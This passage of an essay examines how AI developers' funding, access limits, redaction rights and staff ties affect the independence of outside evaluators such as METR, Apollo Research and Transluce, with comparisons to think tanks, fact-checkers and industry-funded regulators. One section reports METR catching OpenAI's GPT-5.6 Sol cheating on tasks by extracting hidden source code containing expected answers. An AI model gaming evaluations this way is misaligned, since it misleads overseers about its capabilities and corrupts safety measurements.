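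Nobody has produced a message in which Google asked for Lynn's removal. But by Slaughter's own account, Lynn's offense was failing to warn colleagues about work that could affect them, and the 2016 emails show that she feared losing Google's money, among other effects. She told a staff meeting that courtesy requires giving donors a "heads-up" about anything really bad. That is worrying enough, because a critic who has to warn people with ties to the target before speaking will probably speak less often.

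The sums were small relative to New America's budget. The $20 million averaged a little more than $1 million a year over the think tank's 18 years. Its revenue in 2016 was $38 million, of which all corporations together provided 12%. But New America had no endowment and expected to spend far more than it raised in 2017, so losing even a modest donor would have been hard. A rule that no company may provide more than, say, a tenth of a watchdog's income would not have prevented this dispute.

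Afterward, New America began publishing how much each donor gives and for what purpose. It did not adopt a rule on whether staff must warn donors. Lynn's team became an independent organization, the Open Markets Institute, and kept criticizing Google.

### When Meta stopped paying fact-checkers

A funder can also do damage without objecting to anything in particular. In December 2016, Facebook, now Meta, began working with outside fact-checking organizations, which it later paid to rate posts on its platforms. Meta decided what to do about posts the fact-checkers rated false. It also set the limits of their work, exempting politicians' own statements. The program became the largest single source of income for fact-checkers worldwide.

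In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end its fact-checking program in the United States and let users write notes on misleading posts instead. The program closed there in April. Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. They replied that they had only rated posts and that Meta had decided which ones to hide or remove.

Zuckerberg's complaint was about fact-checkers in general, and he could have ended the program just as easily to save money. An organization that relied on Meta for half its budget had about three months to replace the money or lay people off, however good its work was. People who read its work outside Meta's platforms lost out too, since an employee paid partly by Meta might also have checked politicians' speeches. Fact-checkers outside the United States kept their contracts but now knew how quickly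 Meta could end them.

An AI watchdog with editorial freedom may still have to close if a developer stops funding it. If it wants to continue the work the developer pays for, it needs several years' funding in advance or enough savings to operate without the developer.

### Should developers fund AI watchdogs?

There is a reasonable case for developers funding watchdogs. Watchdogs are small compared with the companies they criticize, and some do work the public needs, such as checking whether developers have kept their safety promises. Newspapers have long investigated their own advertisers, which suggests that taking a company's money need not prevent scrutiny of it. If developers fund evaluators but not critics, the people who look for flaws will have much more money than the people who argue over how to respond to them.

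But newspapers have many advertisers, and there are few frontier developers. A watchdog's bias would also be harder to detect than an evaluator's. If METR softened a finding, a careful reader might notice that the conclusion didn't fit the data, but a campaign group that decided not to oppose a developer's lobbying this year would leave no published work to check. Some watchdogs also want things that would cost their funder a lot of money, such as a pause in AI development. A company can't be expected to fund that for long, and a group that wants its money has a reason to ask for something milder.

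The harm depends on how the money arrives.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the watchdog | What the developer can take away | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly grants | The developer | Next year's money | The watchdog has to keep the developer happy |
| Unconditional endowment | The developer, once | Nothing | The developer can pick a mild critic, and the public may still distrust it |
| Donation through an intermediary | The intermediary | Its future gifts to the intermediary | Readers may not see where the money came from |
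| Gifts from employees | Individual employees | Nothing directly | Donors may prefer critics who attack other companies |
| Refusal | Other donors | Nothing | There is less money, and other donors have interests too |

An endowment solves the fact-checkers' problem, because the developer can't ask for the money back, but the tobacco foundation's later history shows its limits. In 2023 Philip Morris ended its agreement with the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and paid it a final sum, which Tobacco Tactics' *Global Action to End Smoking* puts at $140 million. The foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking and said it would take no more tobacco money. Its new chief executive, a longtime campaigner against smoking, said in Asian Trader's *Formerly Philip Morris backed foundation severs ties with nicotine industry* that doubts about its independence could be "laid to rest".

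WHO's *Alert on Philip Morris-funded Foundation name change* (2024) repeated its refusal to work with the foundation and urged governments to refuse too, because the foundation was still operating on the company's money. This seems somewhat harsh, given that Philip Morris could no longer cut off its funding. But the company had chosen the foundation's original mission, and the foundation's bylaws still allow it to accept tobacco money in future.

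The endowment may not last, either. Tobacco Tactics reports that the foundation earned about $5.7 million in dividends and interest in 2025, while its assets fell from $129 million to $115 million. At that rate, the assets would run out in just over eight years. A watchdog with a shrinking endowment would eventually need more money, and its original donor would be an obvious source. To make a watchdog permanently independent, a developer would have to give enough for the investment returns to cover its spending. At a 4% return, a group that spends $4 million a year would need $100 million.

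With an endowment, the developer still chooses who gets the money. An intermediary can make that choice instead, but this works only if the developer doesn't control the intermediary and the recipients disclose where the intermediary's money came from, which the doctor's research center failed to do. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from carmakers and the American government, is a more encouraging example, though it does research and doesn't campaign.

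Gifts from AI companies' employees are safer than gifts from the companies themselves, and they already provide more than a third of Transluce's revenue. But donors' loyalties matter more for a watchdog than for an evaluator. An Anthropic employee may be happy to fund criticism of AI companies in general, but prefer that most of it be about OpenAI.

Groups that campaign for laws or for a pause should refuse developers' money. Developers don't owe them any, and these groups have the most to lose if people suspect that funding influences them. The decision is harder for groups that check whether companies have kept their promises. They could accept money from an endowment if several developers paid into it, a separate body chose the recipients, and no developer could reclaim its share. Until such an arrangement exists, small gifts from many people are better than a large one from a company,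 even if the group has to stay small.

### Money from a rival

A watchdog that refuses OpenAI's money might still take it from one of OpenAI's competitors. A competitor has good reason to fund accurate criticism of another company, but that company can then point to the donor and ignore the criticism. Abdalla and Abdalla note that Google did this to the Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit that investigated Google's influence on academics and had received funding from Oracle, a competitor of Google.

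OpenAI raised the same question about its own critics in court. It was fighting a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owned a competitor, xAI. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) accused him of making it "his project to take down OpenAI". As part of the case, it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

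One was Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53, a California bill on the safety of frontier AI. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports two subpoenas, one to Encode and one to Calvin. OpenAI wanted any documents about Musk's role in founding Encode and any messages between Encode, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said that none existed, according to an account quoted in *OpenAI #15* (Mowshowitz). Several of the nonprofits called the demands far too broad and saw them as an attempt to intimidate.

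OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, rejected this. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he said Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit and OpenAI wanted to know about possible conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. Encode had in fact filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Kwon also said that using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure, that OpenAI wasn't suing Encode or Calvin, and that it had commented on SB 53 without opposing it. OpenAI kept pursuing the wider accusation, and in April 2026 it asked two state attorneys general to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

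It was fair for OpenAI to ask who funds these groups. Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, long before he started xAI, and a group that attacked OpenAI while secretly funded by a competitor would be misleading the public. Encode had also chosen to take part in the lawsuit. But a small nonprofit has to use its time and money to answer a subpoena, even if it has nothing to hand over, while OpenAI can pay lawyers indefinitely. Other critics may decide to keep quiet as a result, whether or not OpenAI intended that.

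Funding from a developer's rivals does less harm when anyone can check the work it pays for, such as a test showing that a model gives dangerous advice. A competitor-funded group's judgment about which company is the most reckless would be much harder to trust. Taking money from every developer would not keep critics balanced either, because each company would willingly fund criticism of the others, but none would want to fund arguments for a law that restrained them all.

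Watchdogs can partly protect themselves by publishing the names of their large donors and the amounts, as New America now does. A company with doubts about a critic's funding could then look it up, and a judge would have more reason to refuse a broad demand for documents. But some donors give only if they can stay anonymous, and donors who work for a developer may fear for their jobs if they are named.

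## Does refusing developers' money make an evaluator independent?

Refusing developers' fees makes an evaluator more independent, because developers can't threaten to stop paying it. But a developer still decides what the evaluator may see, how long it may look, which employees it may question and how much of the evidence it may publish. The developer can also decline to invite the evaluator back, or offer one of the evaluator's staff a better job. METR takes no money from AI companies, yet its recent reports show how much an unpaid evaluator still depends on a company's permission.

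### A report that OpenAI had to approve

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report. METR explained in a footnote that both organizations informally understood this as a check for confidential information. METR did not change any conclusions or soften any wording because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to mistake the evaluation for "robust formal oversight".

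The report that OpenAI approved was unflattering. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The cheating also made METR's main measurement unreliable. That measurement is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The result was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

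METR trusted none of these figures, but it still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others at software and research tasks. It based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. When its own test failed, METR had to rely on the company's information, as a paid evaluator would have.

It is somewhat reassuring that OpenAI approved an embarrassing report. But the public sees only the reports a company approves, so this one can't show how OpenAI would have handled a much more embarrassing one.

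Evaluators who take OpenAI's money work under similar rules. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, testers must get written approval before they publish their work, and the company says it checks for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. Some excerpts are more generous. One ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish noncommercial work based on versions that OpenAI has already released. But two years is a long wait when a developer replaces its models several times a year. Turning down a fee therefore gained METR little extra freedom to publish its work at OpenAI.

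### What Anthropic let METR say

METR had better terms for its November assessment of Anthropic. It could freely state its main conclusions about risk, although Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence.

Anthropic was more willing to show METR information than to have it published. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw more than it had expected to, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance.

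This access let METR check a public claim against a private one. In August, according to Brinsa, Anthropic stated in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under twofold and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

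METR disagreed with Anthropic on a second point the same day. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's previous report more bluntly, saying that the section on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion. METR complained, among other things, that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence about risk.

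Anthropic gave METR more access after the May review, perhaps because of it. This is the best available evidence that METR can criticize Anthropic without losing access. But the stakes have been fairly low so far, because METR has agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. Nobody knows how Anthropic would treat an evaluator that told it to stop training its most valuable model.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He repeated Anthropic's earlier defense that the details could help other developers speed up. That is a serious reason, since methods for speeding up AI research could be dangerous if misused. But Anthropic also had a large financial interest in what the public read, because it was planning to sell shares on the stock market later that month. It isn't obvious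 whether that interest would have favored disclosure or redaction, since investors might welcome signs of rapid progress that would alarm legislators.

Redactions do the most damage when evidence is ambiguous, because readers must then trust the evaluator's judgment as well as its honesty. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. METR itself thought readers had to trust it "much more than would be ideal".

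Cotra, who works at METR, had described this danger in September. She thinks outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should be able to read the evidence and judge hard scientific questions for themselves. They could then tell which evaluators were competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing friendly ones. She thought METR's report on the Hugging Face incident came fairly close to this standard. The Anthropic assessment fell well short of it.

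The same kind of redaction right can also do almost no harm. In METR's trial with four developers earlier in the year, each company decided which of its non-public evidence METR could publish, but none had editorial control. METR reported that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions. With a right that broad, the outcome depends on how much the company chooses to withhold, and the evaluator doesn't know that until it has finished the work.

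### What OpenAI agreed to in November

In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff employee-like access. The four groups that signed agreements with OpenAI in November got less access, and each group's access was different.

Transluce has six weeks from early December, including Christmas and New Year. Its staff can use a handful of models, read the models' raw reasoning and examine selected alignment tests. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems.

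Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it will study at least one such model. This is a severe restriction, because evaluators began working inside developers largely to examine models before release. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving its testers, it could not tell the public. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is a useful protection because someone other than OpenAI's managers will read them, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

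Apollo Research has a larger team and four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. An unusual rule quoted by Mowshowitz lets Apollo publish what it learns in conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as the system's logs, before it can publish this. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's faulty memory, but it also gives the company some control over which of its employees' statements Apollo can publish.

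Apollo Research calls its right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential to the pilot. Apollo has also worked with OpenAI to stress-test training methods meant to prevent scheming. That experience should make it a better evaluator of those methods, but may also make it less inclined to conclude that they don't work.

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but the agreement covers no other runs. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, the fourth group, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which counts in favor of its independence, but most evaluators would find it hard to forget that a client might pay that much for them.

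Some researchers found these terms disappointing. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

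OpenAI can also influence when findings are published. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles it published in September for outside assessors include time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. A delay makes good sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but less for a finding that OpenAI's tests are unreliable, which customers and legislators would want to know at once.

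| Evaluation | What the evaluator can see | What the developer can keep out of print | What the evaluator can tell readers about the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four developers, February to March 2026 | Leading internal models and non-public evidence about how the companies control them | Non-public evidence | Whether anything important to the conclusions is missing |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model, its raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | Anything that depends on non-public information, including conclusions about risk | That OpenAI had to approve the report |
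| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data and interviews, though Anthropic could refuse requests | Any non-public information, though METR could state its main conclusions | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings relied on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and some staff | Confidential information, and unconfirmed statements by employees | How redactions and refusals limit its conclusions |
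| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | A handful of models, with selected tests and transcripts | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |

METR and Transluce took no payment for the work in this table, but the terms still vary widely, so a reader can't infer them from the lack of payment. OpenAI had the power to block METR's conclusions about risk in June, while Anthropic did not use any such power in November.

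### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. On October 9, less than a month after Altman promised evaluators employee-like access, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information.

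The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

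Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the three disclosed and what their instructions were. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and an agreement with METR need not cover everything an employee might send. But the dismissals could make METR's work harder even if they were fully justified. An engineer who hears that colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute involving METR, and who doesn't know exactly what they did wrong, has good reason to tell evaluators as little as possible.

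Clear written rules would help. Under the November agreement, Apollo can talk freely to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. The approved employees now know they are allowed to speak. But an employee with a complaint about management, who may be the person an evaluator most needs to hear from, would have to make it with the company's knowledge.

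### The open letter and AEF-1

Evaluators have tried to agree on the terms they should insist on. The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on September 18, the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture. The signatories rule out payment that depends on the findings and "other significant commercial business" with the developer. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also say frontier developers should not own or govern evaluators.

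The letter also covers ways a company could influence an evaluator it doesn't fund. Under its terms, a company could redact a report only through a time-limited process and only to protect certain interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. Evaluators would have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, and could talk privately with staff and contact the board directly. They would also be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits.

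None of the arrangements in the table clearly meets all these conditions. Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information was broader than the one in the letter, although Anthropic's stated reason, protecting secrets that could help competitors, might well have qualified. OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models would be hard to justify under the letter. Transluce accepted that ban eight weeks after its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity.

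I don't think this makes Transluce hypocritical. It published the terms and said that its access was not comparable to an employee's. It could have held out for better terms, but OpenAI might then have chosen another evaluator or none. Unless a law gives evaluators a right of access, they need a developer's cooperation much more than the developer needs any one of them.

Anthropic doesn't own Accenture, and nothing suggests that Accenture's payment depends on what it finds. But the two companies also have their joint business promoting Claude. Although that business may be a small part of Accenture's total revenue, it could be worth more to Accenture than the evaluation work, and Anthropic could reduce it if it disliked a report. The condition exists to keep evaluators from having something else to lose, so whether the joint business is significant should be judged against the evaluation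 work, and Accenture fails on that basis.

Giving the work to Accenture's Faculty unit doesn't solve this, because the AI Evaluator Forum's condition applies to the whole evaluation organization. A separate unit might protect individual evaluators from colleagues who sell Claude, but both groups answer to the same top managers, who would know that losing Anthropic's goodwill would hurt Accenture.

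AEF-1, the forum's standard, turns some of these principles into statements that an evaluator can check off and publish. One is that the developer did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator, and another is that the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest. The checklist includes questions about shareholdings and about whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or its direct competitors. AEF-1 doesn't seem to rule out fees, since Transluce follows it and has a policy that allows paid evaluations.

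### Job offers and other gaps in AEF-1

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AEF-1 standard would let through conflicts of interest that medical and scientific journals have caught for years. Its question about employment covers only people who work for the evaluator and the developer at the same time. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

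Some evaluators' staff have had job ties to the developers they assessed. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR was assessing the company, but METR answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention the earlier job. A co-author of a Transluce evaluation of GPT-4o had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to that model's system card.

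METR disclosed the job discussions in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which a conscientious evaluator would apply to a job offer even without a specific question about it. The gap is therefore less serious for METR than for an evaluator that does only what the checklist requires. But disclosure is a weak remedy. Refusing fees keeps developers' money out of METR's budget, whereas a job offer goes to one person and could be worth several times a nonprofit salary. Someone negotiating for a job at Anthropic should therefore have no part in evaluating the company.

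AEF-1 also offers weak protection against competitors' influence. It bars control of an evaluator by the developer under evaluation but not by that developer's rivals, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares a rival holds in it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and the public announcements don't show whether it does. OpenAI knew whom it was hiring, so the conflict may trouble readers more than it troubles OpenAI.

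His objection about future access is the hardest to answer. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle with the developer, and no checklist can remove it. Disclosing the problem wouldn't tell readers much, because it applies to every evaluator that hopes to return. The remedy has to be in the contract, which could, for instance, set a fixed term of several years that the developer can't end because of a finding.

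### Friends in a small field

Gyges's essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* answers "No" in its subtitle and focuses mostly on personal relationships. Besides the social ties it has disclosed, METR works from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some AI companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. By that standard, he thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic.

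Gyges also traces ties among the leaders. Holden Karnofsky used to run Coefficient Giving, which funded the organization that METR grew out of, and METR thanked him in some of its early work. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Several prominent METR employees previously held senior roles at Coefficient Giving. Gyges argues that an auditor wouldn't be allowed to have such ties, though he names no finding that they changed.

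Few people understand how companies train and monitor frontier models, and most of them have worked at a developer, studied with people who work at one, or applied for the same jobs. A rule that excluded everyone with a friend at Anthropic might leave evaluators whom any competent engineer could talk out of a correct suspicion. Panels that write treatment guidelines for heart disease have a similar problem, because many of the leading experts have worked with drug companies.

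This reply explains why the ties exist, but it doesn't make them harmless, and evaluators can do more about them than it suggests. Bak-Coleman notes that American heart associations let guideline panelists with a relevant company tie discuss the recommendations it affects but not vote on them. METR could similarly let employees with close friends at Anthropic explain technical details but have others draw the conclusions. With about 35 employees, it may struggle to do this for every company at once. It could more easily move to an office that doesn't house any AI company's staff. Gyges suggests hiring an accounting firm to publicly review METR for conflicts of interest, which seems affordable for an organization with $71 million in recent commitments.

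Personal ties also matter less when outsiders can check the work. If METR had published all its evidence about Anthropic, a skeptic with no friends in the industry could have reanalyzed it and identified any judgments that sympathy had biased. Anthropic's redactions made that impossible for most of the best evidence. Readers who worry about METR's friendships therefore have more reason to worry about its report on Anthropic than about its tests of public models, which anyone can repeat.

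Gyges's argument about power is stronger. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't remove its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. METR made a similar admission when it told the public not to rely on its work on GPT-5.6 Sol for formal accountability. METR's findings can still be correct and useful, but they can't replace oversight by an inspector the company can't remove.

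### Paid with the right to publish, or unpaid without it

Suppose outsiders evaluate 100 models, 20 of which have a serious problem. An evaluator that takes no money from developers finds all 20, but the developers block every unfavorable report. The public gets 80 correct favorable reports and no warnings. An evaluator paid by the developers also finds all 20 and plays down 4 of them, but the developers can't stop it from publishing. The public gets 16 warnings and 84 favorable reports, 4 of which are wrong.

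The numbers are invented, but they show why an evaluator's published record can mislead. Despite its mistakes, the paid evaluator was much more useful than the unpaid one, which never published a false reassurance but also never warned anyone about a dangerous model.

Two changes would narrow the gap. If the public knew which 100 models the unpaid evaluator had examined, the 20 missing reports would look suspicious. Letting evaluators announce every evaluation at the start, and say when a company has blocked a report, would recover much of the information lost to a veto. The paid evaluator would also lose most of its value if the fee had a stronger effect. If it played down four-fifths of the problems, 16 of its 96 favorable reports would be wrong, and a favorable report would raise the chance that a model was safe only from 80% to 83%.

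Paid work with firm publication rights can be more independent than unpaid work without them, as long as the fee makes the evaluator only slightly more lenient. The effect is more likely to be small if the developer can't cancel the contract after a bad report. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol would have been more independent if METR had taken a fixed fee in advance and had a guaranteed right to publish its conclusions. Instead, METR relied on an informal understanding, which OpenAI seems to have honored but could have ignored.

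That isn't a reason for METR to start charging, because it already has donors and a fee would give developers one more thing to take away. But an evaluator that has to bargain should care more about the right to publish than about staying unpaid, and readers should check the redaction terms before checking who paid. Accenture, which takes Anthropic's money and sells Anthropic's products, will need at least as much freedom as METR had in November to state its conclusions and say what Anthropic removed.

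## Can developers pay without controlling whom they pay?

When a developer hires an evaluator directly, it chooses the evaluator, agrees on the price, and decides whether to hire it again. Other arrangements give some of those decisions to a fund, an insurer, or a government. These arrangements differ in who sets the amount, who selects the evaluator, who can stop the payments, and what happens if a developer refuses to pay.

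### Contracts that are hard to cancel

Under a direct contract, such as Anthropic's with Accenture, the developer pays the evaluator directly. Another developer that doesn't want an evaluation can choose not to commission one.

A contract can limit the developer's power by fixing the fee in advance, forbidding cancellation because of a finding, and guaranteeing the evaluator's right to publish its conclusions. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, want companies to commit in a single agreement to several years of funding and to access, including access to unreleased models, so that they can't quietly withdraw either.

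A long contract weakens an evaluator's incentive to be lenient but may not remove it. Take the evaluator from the earlier example, whose client pays $2 million a year and whose future fees are worth $18 million to it today. If the client guarantees the next five years' fees, about $7.4 million of that is safe, but the other $10.6 million still depends on renewal. If a critical report adds 50 percentage points to the chance of losing the renewal, leniency gains the evaluator $5.3 million, slightly more than the $5 million it expects to lose from exposure. By the end of the fifth year, the whole $18 million depends on renewal again.

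A long, non-renewable term would remove that temptation. But when the term ended, the developer would lose an evaluator that had learned its systems, and it could still choose a more lenient one next.

### A fund that companies join by choice

In a pooled fund, several developers pay into a common account and someone else hires the evaluators. Under a proposal in Tech Policy Press, developers would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to an AI Assessment Fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from companies and civil society, and set the conditions for becoming an evaluator. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, move them to a different company after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference.

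Under this plan, no developer could punish an evaluator directly, but any developer could stop contributing to the fund. If four companies paid $35 million each and one left after a harsh report, the fund would lose a quarter of its income. The fund's administrator would know this when choosing evaluators, so some of the pressure would move from the evaluators to the administrator.

The proposal suggests that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, perhaps by expanding one it already has. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the Forum's founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and several philanthropic donors have supported that existing fund since October 2023. It has paid for two rounds of research grants and amounts to a little over $10 million. Anthropic expects to invest about a hundred times that amount in its arrangement with Accenture.

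The Forum's fund also shows how easily a separation between payers and recipients can disappear. The nonprofit Meridian Institute first administered it, and OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* promised an advisory committee that would include independent experts and people from AI companies. In June 2025 Meridian announced it was closing, and the Forum began running the fund itself. There is no sign that the companies wanted this or have interfered with a grant. But no rule required the Forum to find another administrator, so the companies' own association now manages money meant for independent research.

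### Carmakers and the Health Effects Institute

A pooled fund can last much longer if a government also contributes. The Health Effects Institute, an American nonprofit founded in 1980, studies the effects of air pollution. Its *HEI Sponsors* describes its funding as typically balanced between the Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry. No carmaker's executive sits on the institute's board. A committee almost entirely of academics chooses the research, and a separate committee reviews the results.

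The institute has published findings that its industrial sponsors would not have welcomed. Industry groups and lawmakers had questioned two studies linking fine particles to early death, which the government had used to justify stricter air standards in 1997. The institute organized a reanalysis that confirmed the original findings in 2000, according to the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025). This is only one case, and the institute chose to highlight it, but it was a hard test because the studies supported costly regulation and some of the institute's sponsors made engines that emit such particles.

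Its finances are less reassuring.

| Year to June | EPA grants for air pollution research | Industry contributions | Industry's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $4.30 million | $5.27 million | 55% |
| 2025 | $2.22 million | $5.25 million | 70% |

Industry's share rose without any action by the companies, because the government cut its grants. The EPA also more than doubled its contracts for a separate energy program, to $5.1 million, so the agency still provided over half of the institute's total income. But funding for the original program was no longer balanced. The institute spent about $2.5 million more than it received that year, leaving net assets of $5.9 million. A joint fund for AI would need a rule for what happens when one side pays less, such as a limit on industry's share or a reserve large enough to cover a bad year.

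The institute has two advantages over an AI evaluator. Its annual report lists 19 vehicle and engine makers among its sponsors, so it could survive the loss of any one of them. It also studies pollution in general, so a worrying result usually hurts Ford about as much as Toyota. An evaluator that finds a flaw in one developer's model gives that developer a much stronger reason to stop paying.

### Charges that companies can't refuse

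Britain now charges gambling companies a compulsory levy to fund research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm. Companies previously had to contribute but could choose the amount, and the government said that some gave as little as £1 a year. Much of that money went through a charity, GambleAware. In 2022 the health service in England announced that it would stop taking the charity's money for its gambling clinics, partly because some patients were uncomfortable using services that the industry paid for.

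The levy began in April 2025. Companies pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings, depending on the type of gambling, and the government expected this to raise about £100 million a year. Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research, and public bodies decide who receives the money. A company that dislikes a researcher's findings can no longer redirect its money to someone else. It is too early to know whether the research has become better or more critical.

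The change also took away GambleAware's main source of money, and GambleAware announced that it would close by the end of March 2026. A sudden AI levy could similarly damage evaluators that rely on developers' contracts, at a time when few other people can do the work. Legislators could avoid this by phasing the levy in and letting existing evaluators apply for the money it raises.

American nuclear companies have paid most of the cost of their own regulator for more than three decades. In the 2024 fiscal year, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a budget of about $944 million and recovered roughly $800 million of it in fees. It charges more than $300 an hour for reviews and inspections, and each operating power reactor also owes a yearly fee of more than $5 million. Congress sets the budget, so a company that resents an inspector can't cut the inspector's pay. The company can still lobby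 Congress over the size of the budget and the fees, and a law signed in 2019 capped the yearly fee for reactors.

Secure funding hasn't always made the regulator strict. In late 2001 it let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone an inspection for cracks by several weeks. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. The regulator's own inspector general concluded that it had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense. The regulator disputed this. Fees probably weren't the cause, because the owner would have owed them either way. Officials who deal with the same companies for years may start to give too much weight to those companies' costs, and a levy doesn't prevent that.

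The European Union charges large online platforms a fee to fund the European Commission's work under the Digital Services Act. The fee raised about €45 million in its first year. Meta and TikTok went to court over how the Commission had calculated it. In September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled for them because the Commission had set out its method of counting users in the wrong kind of legal instrument. The court kept the fee in force for up to a year while the Commission corrected this. The lawsuits did not stop the Commission from acting against the two companies, and the next month it announced preliminary findings that both had broken the act.

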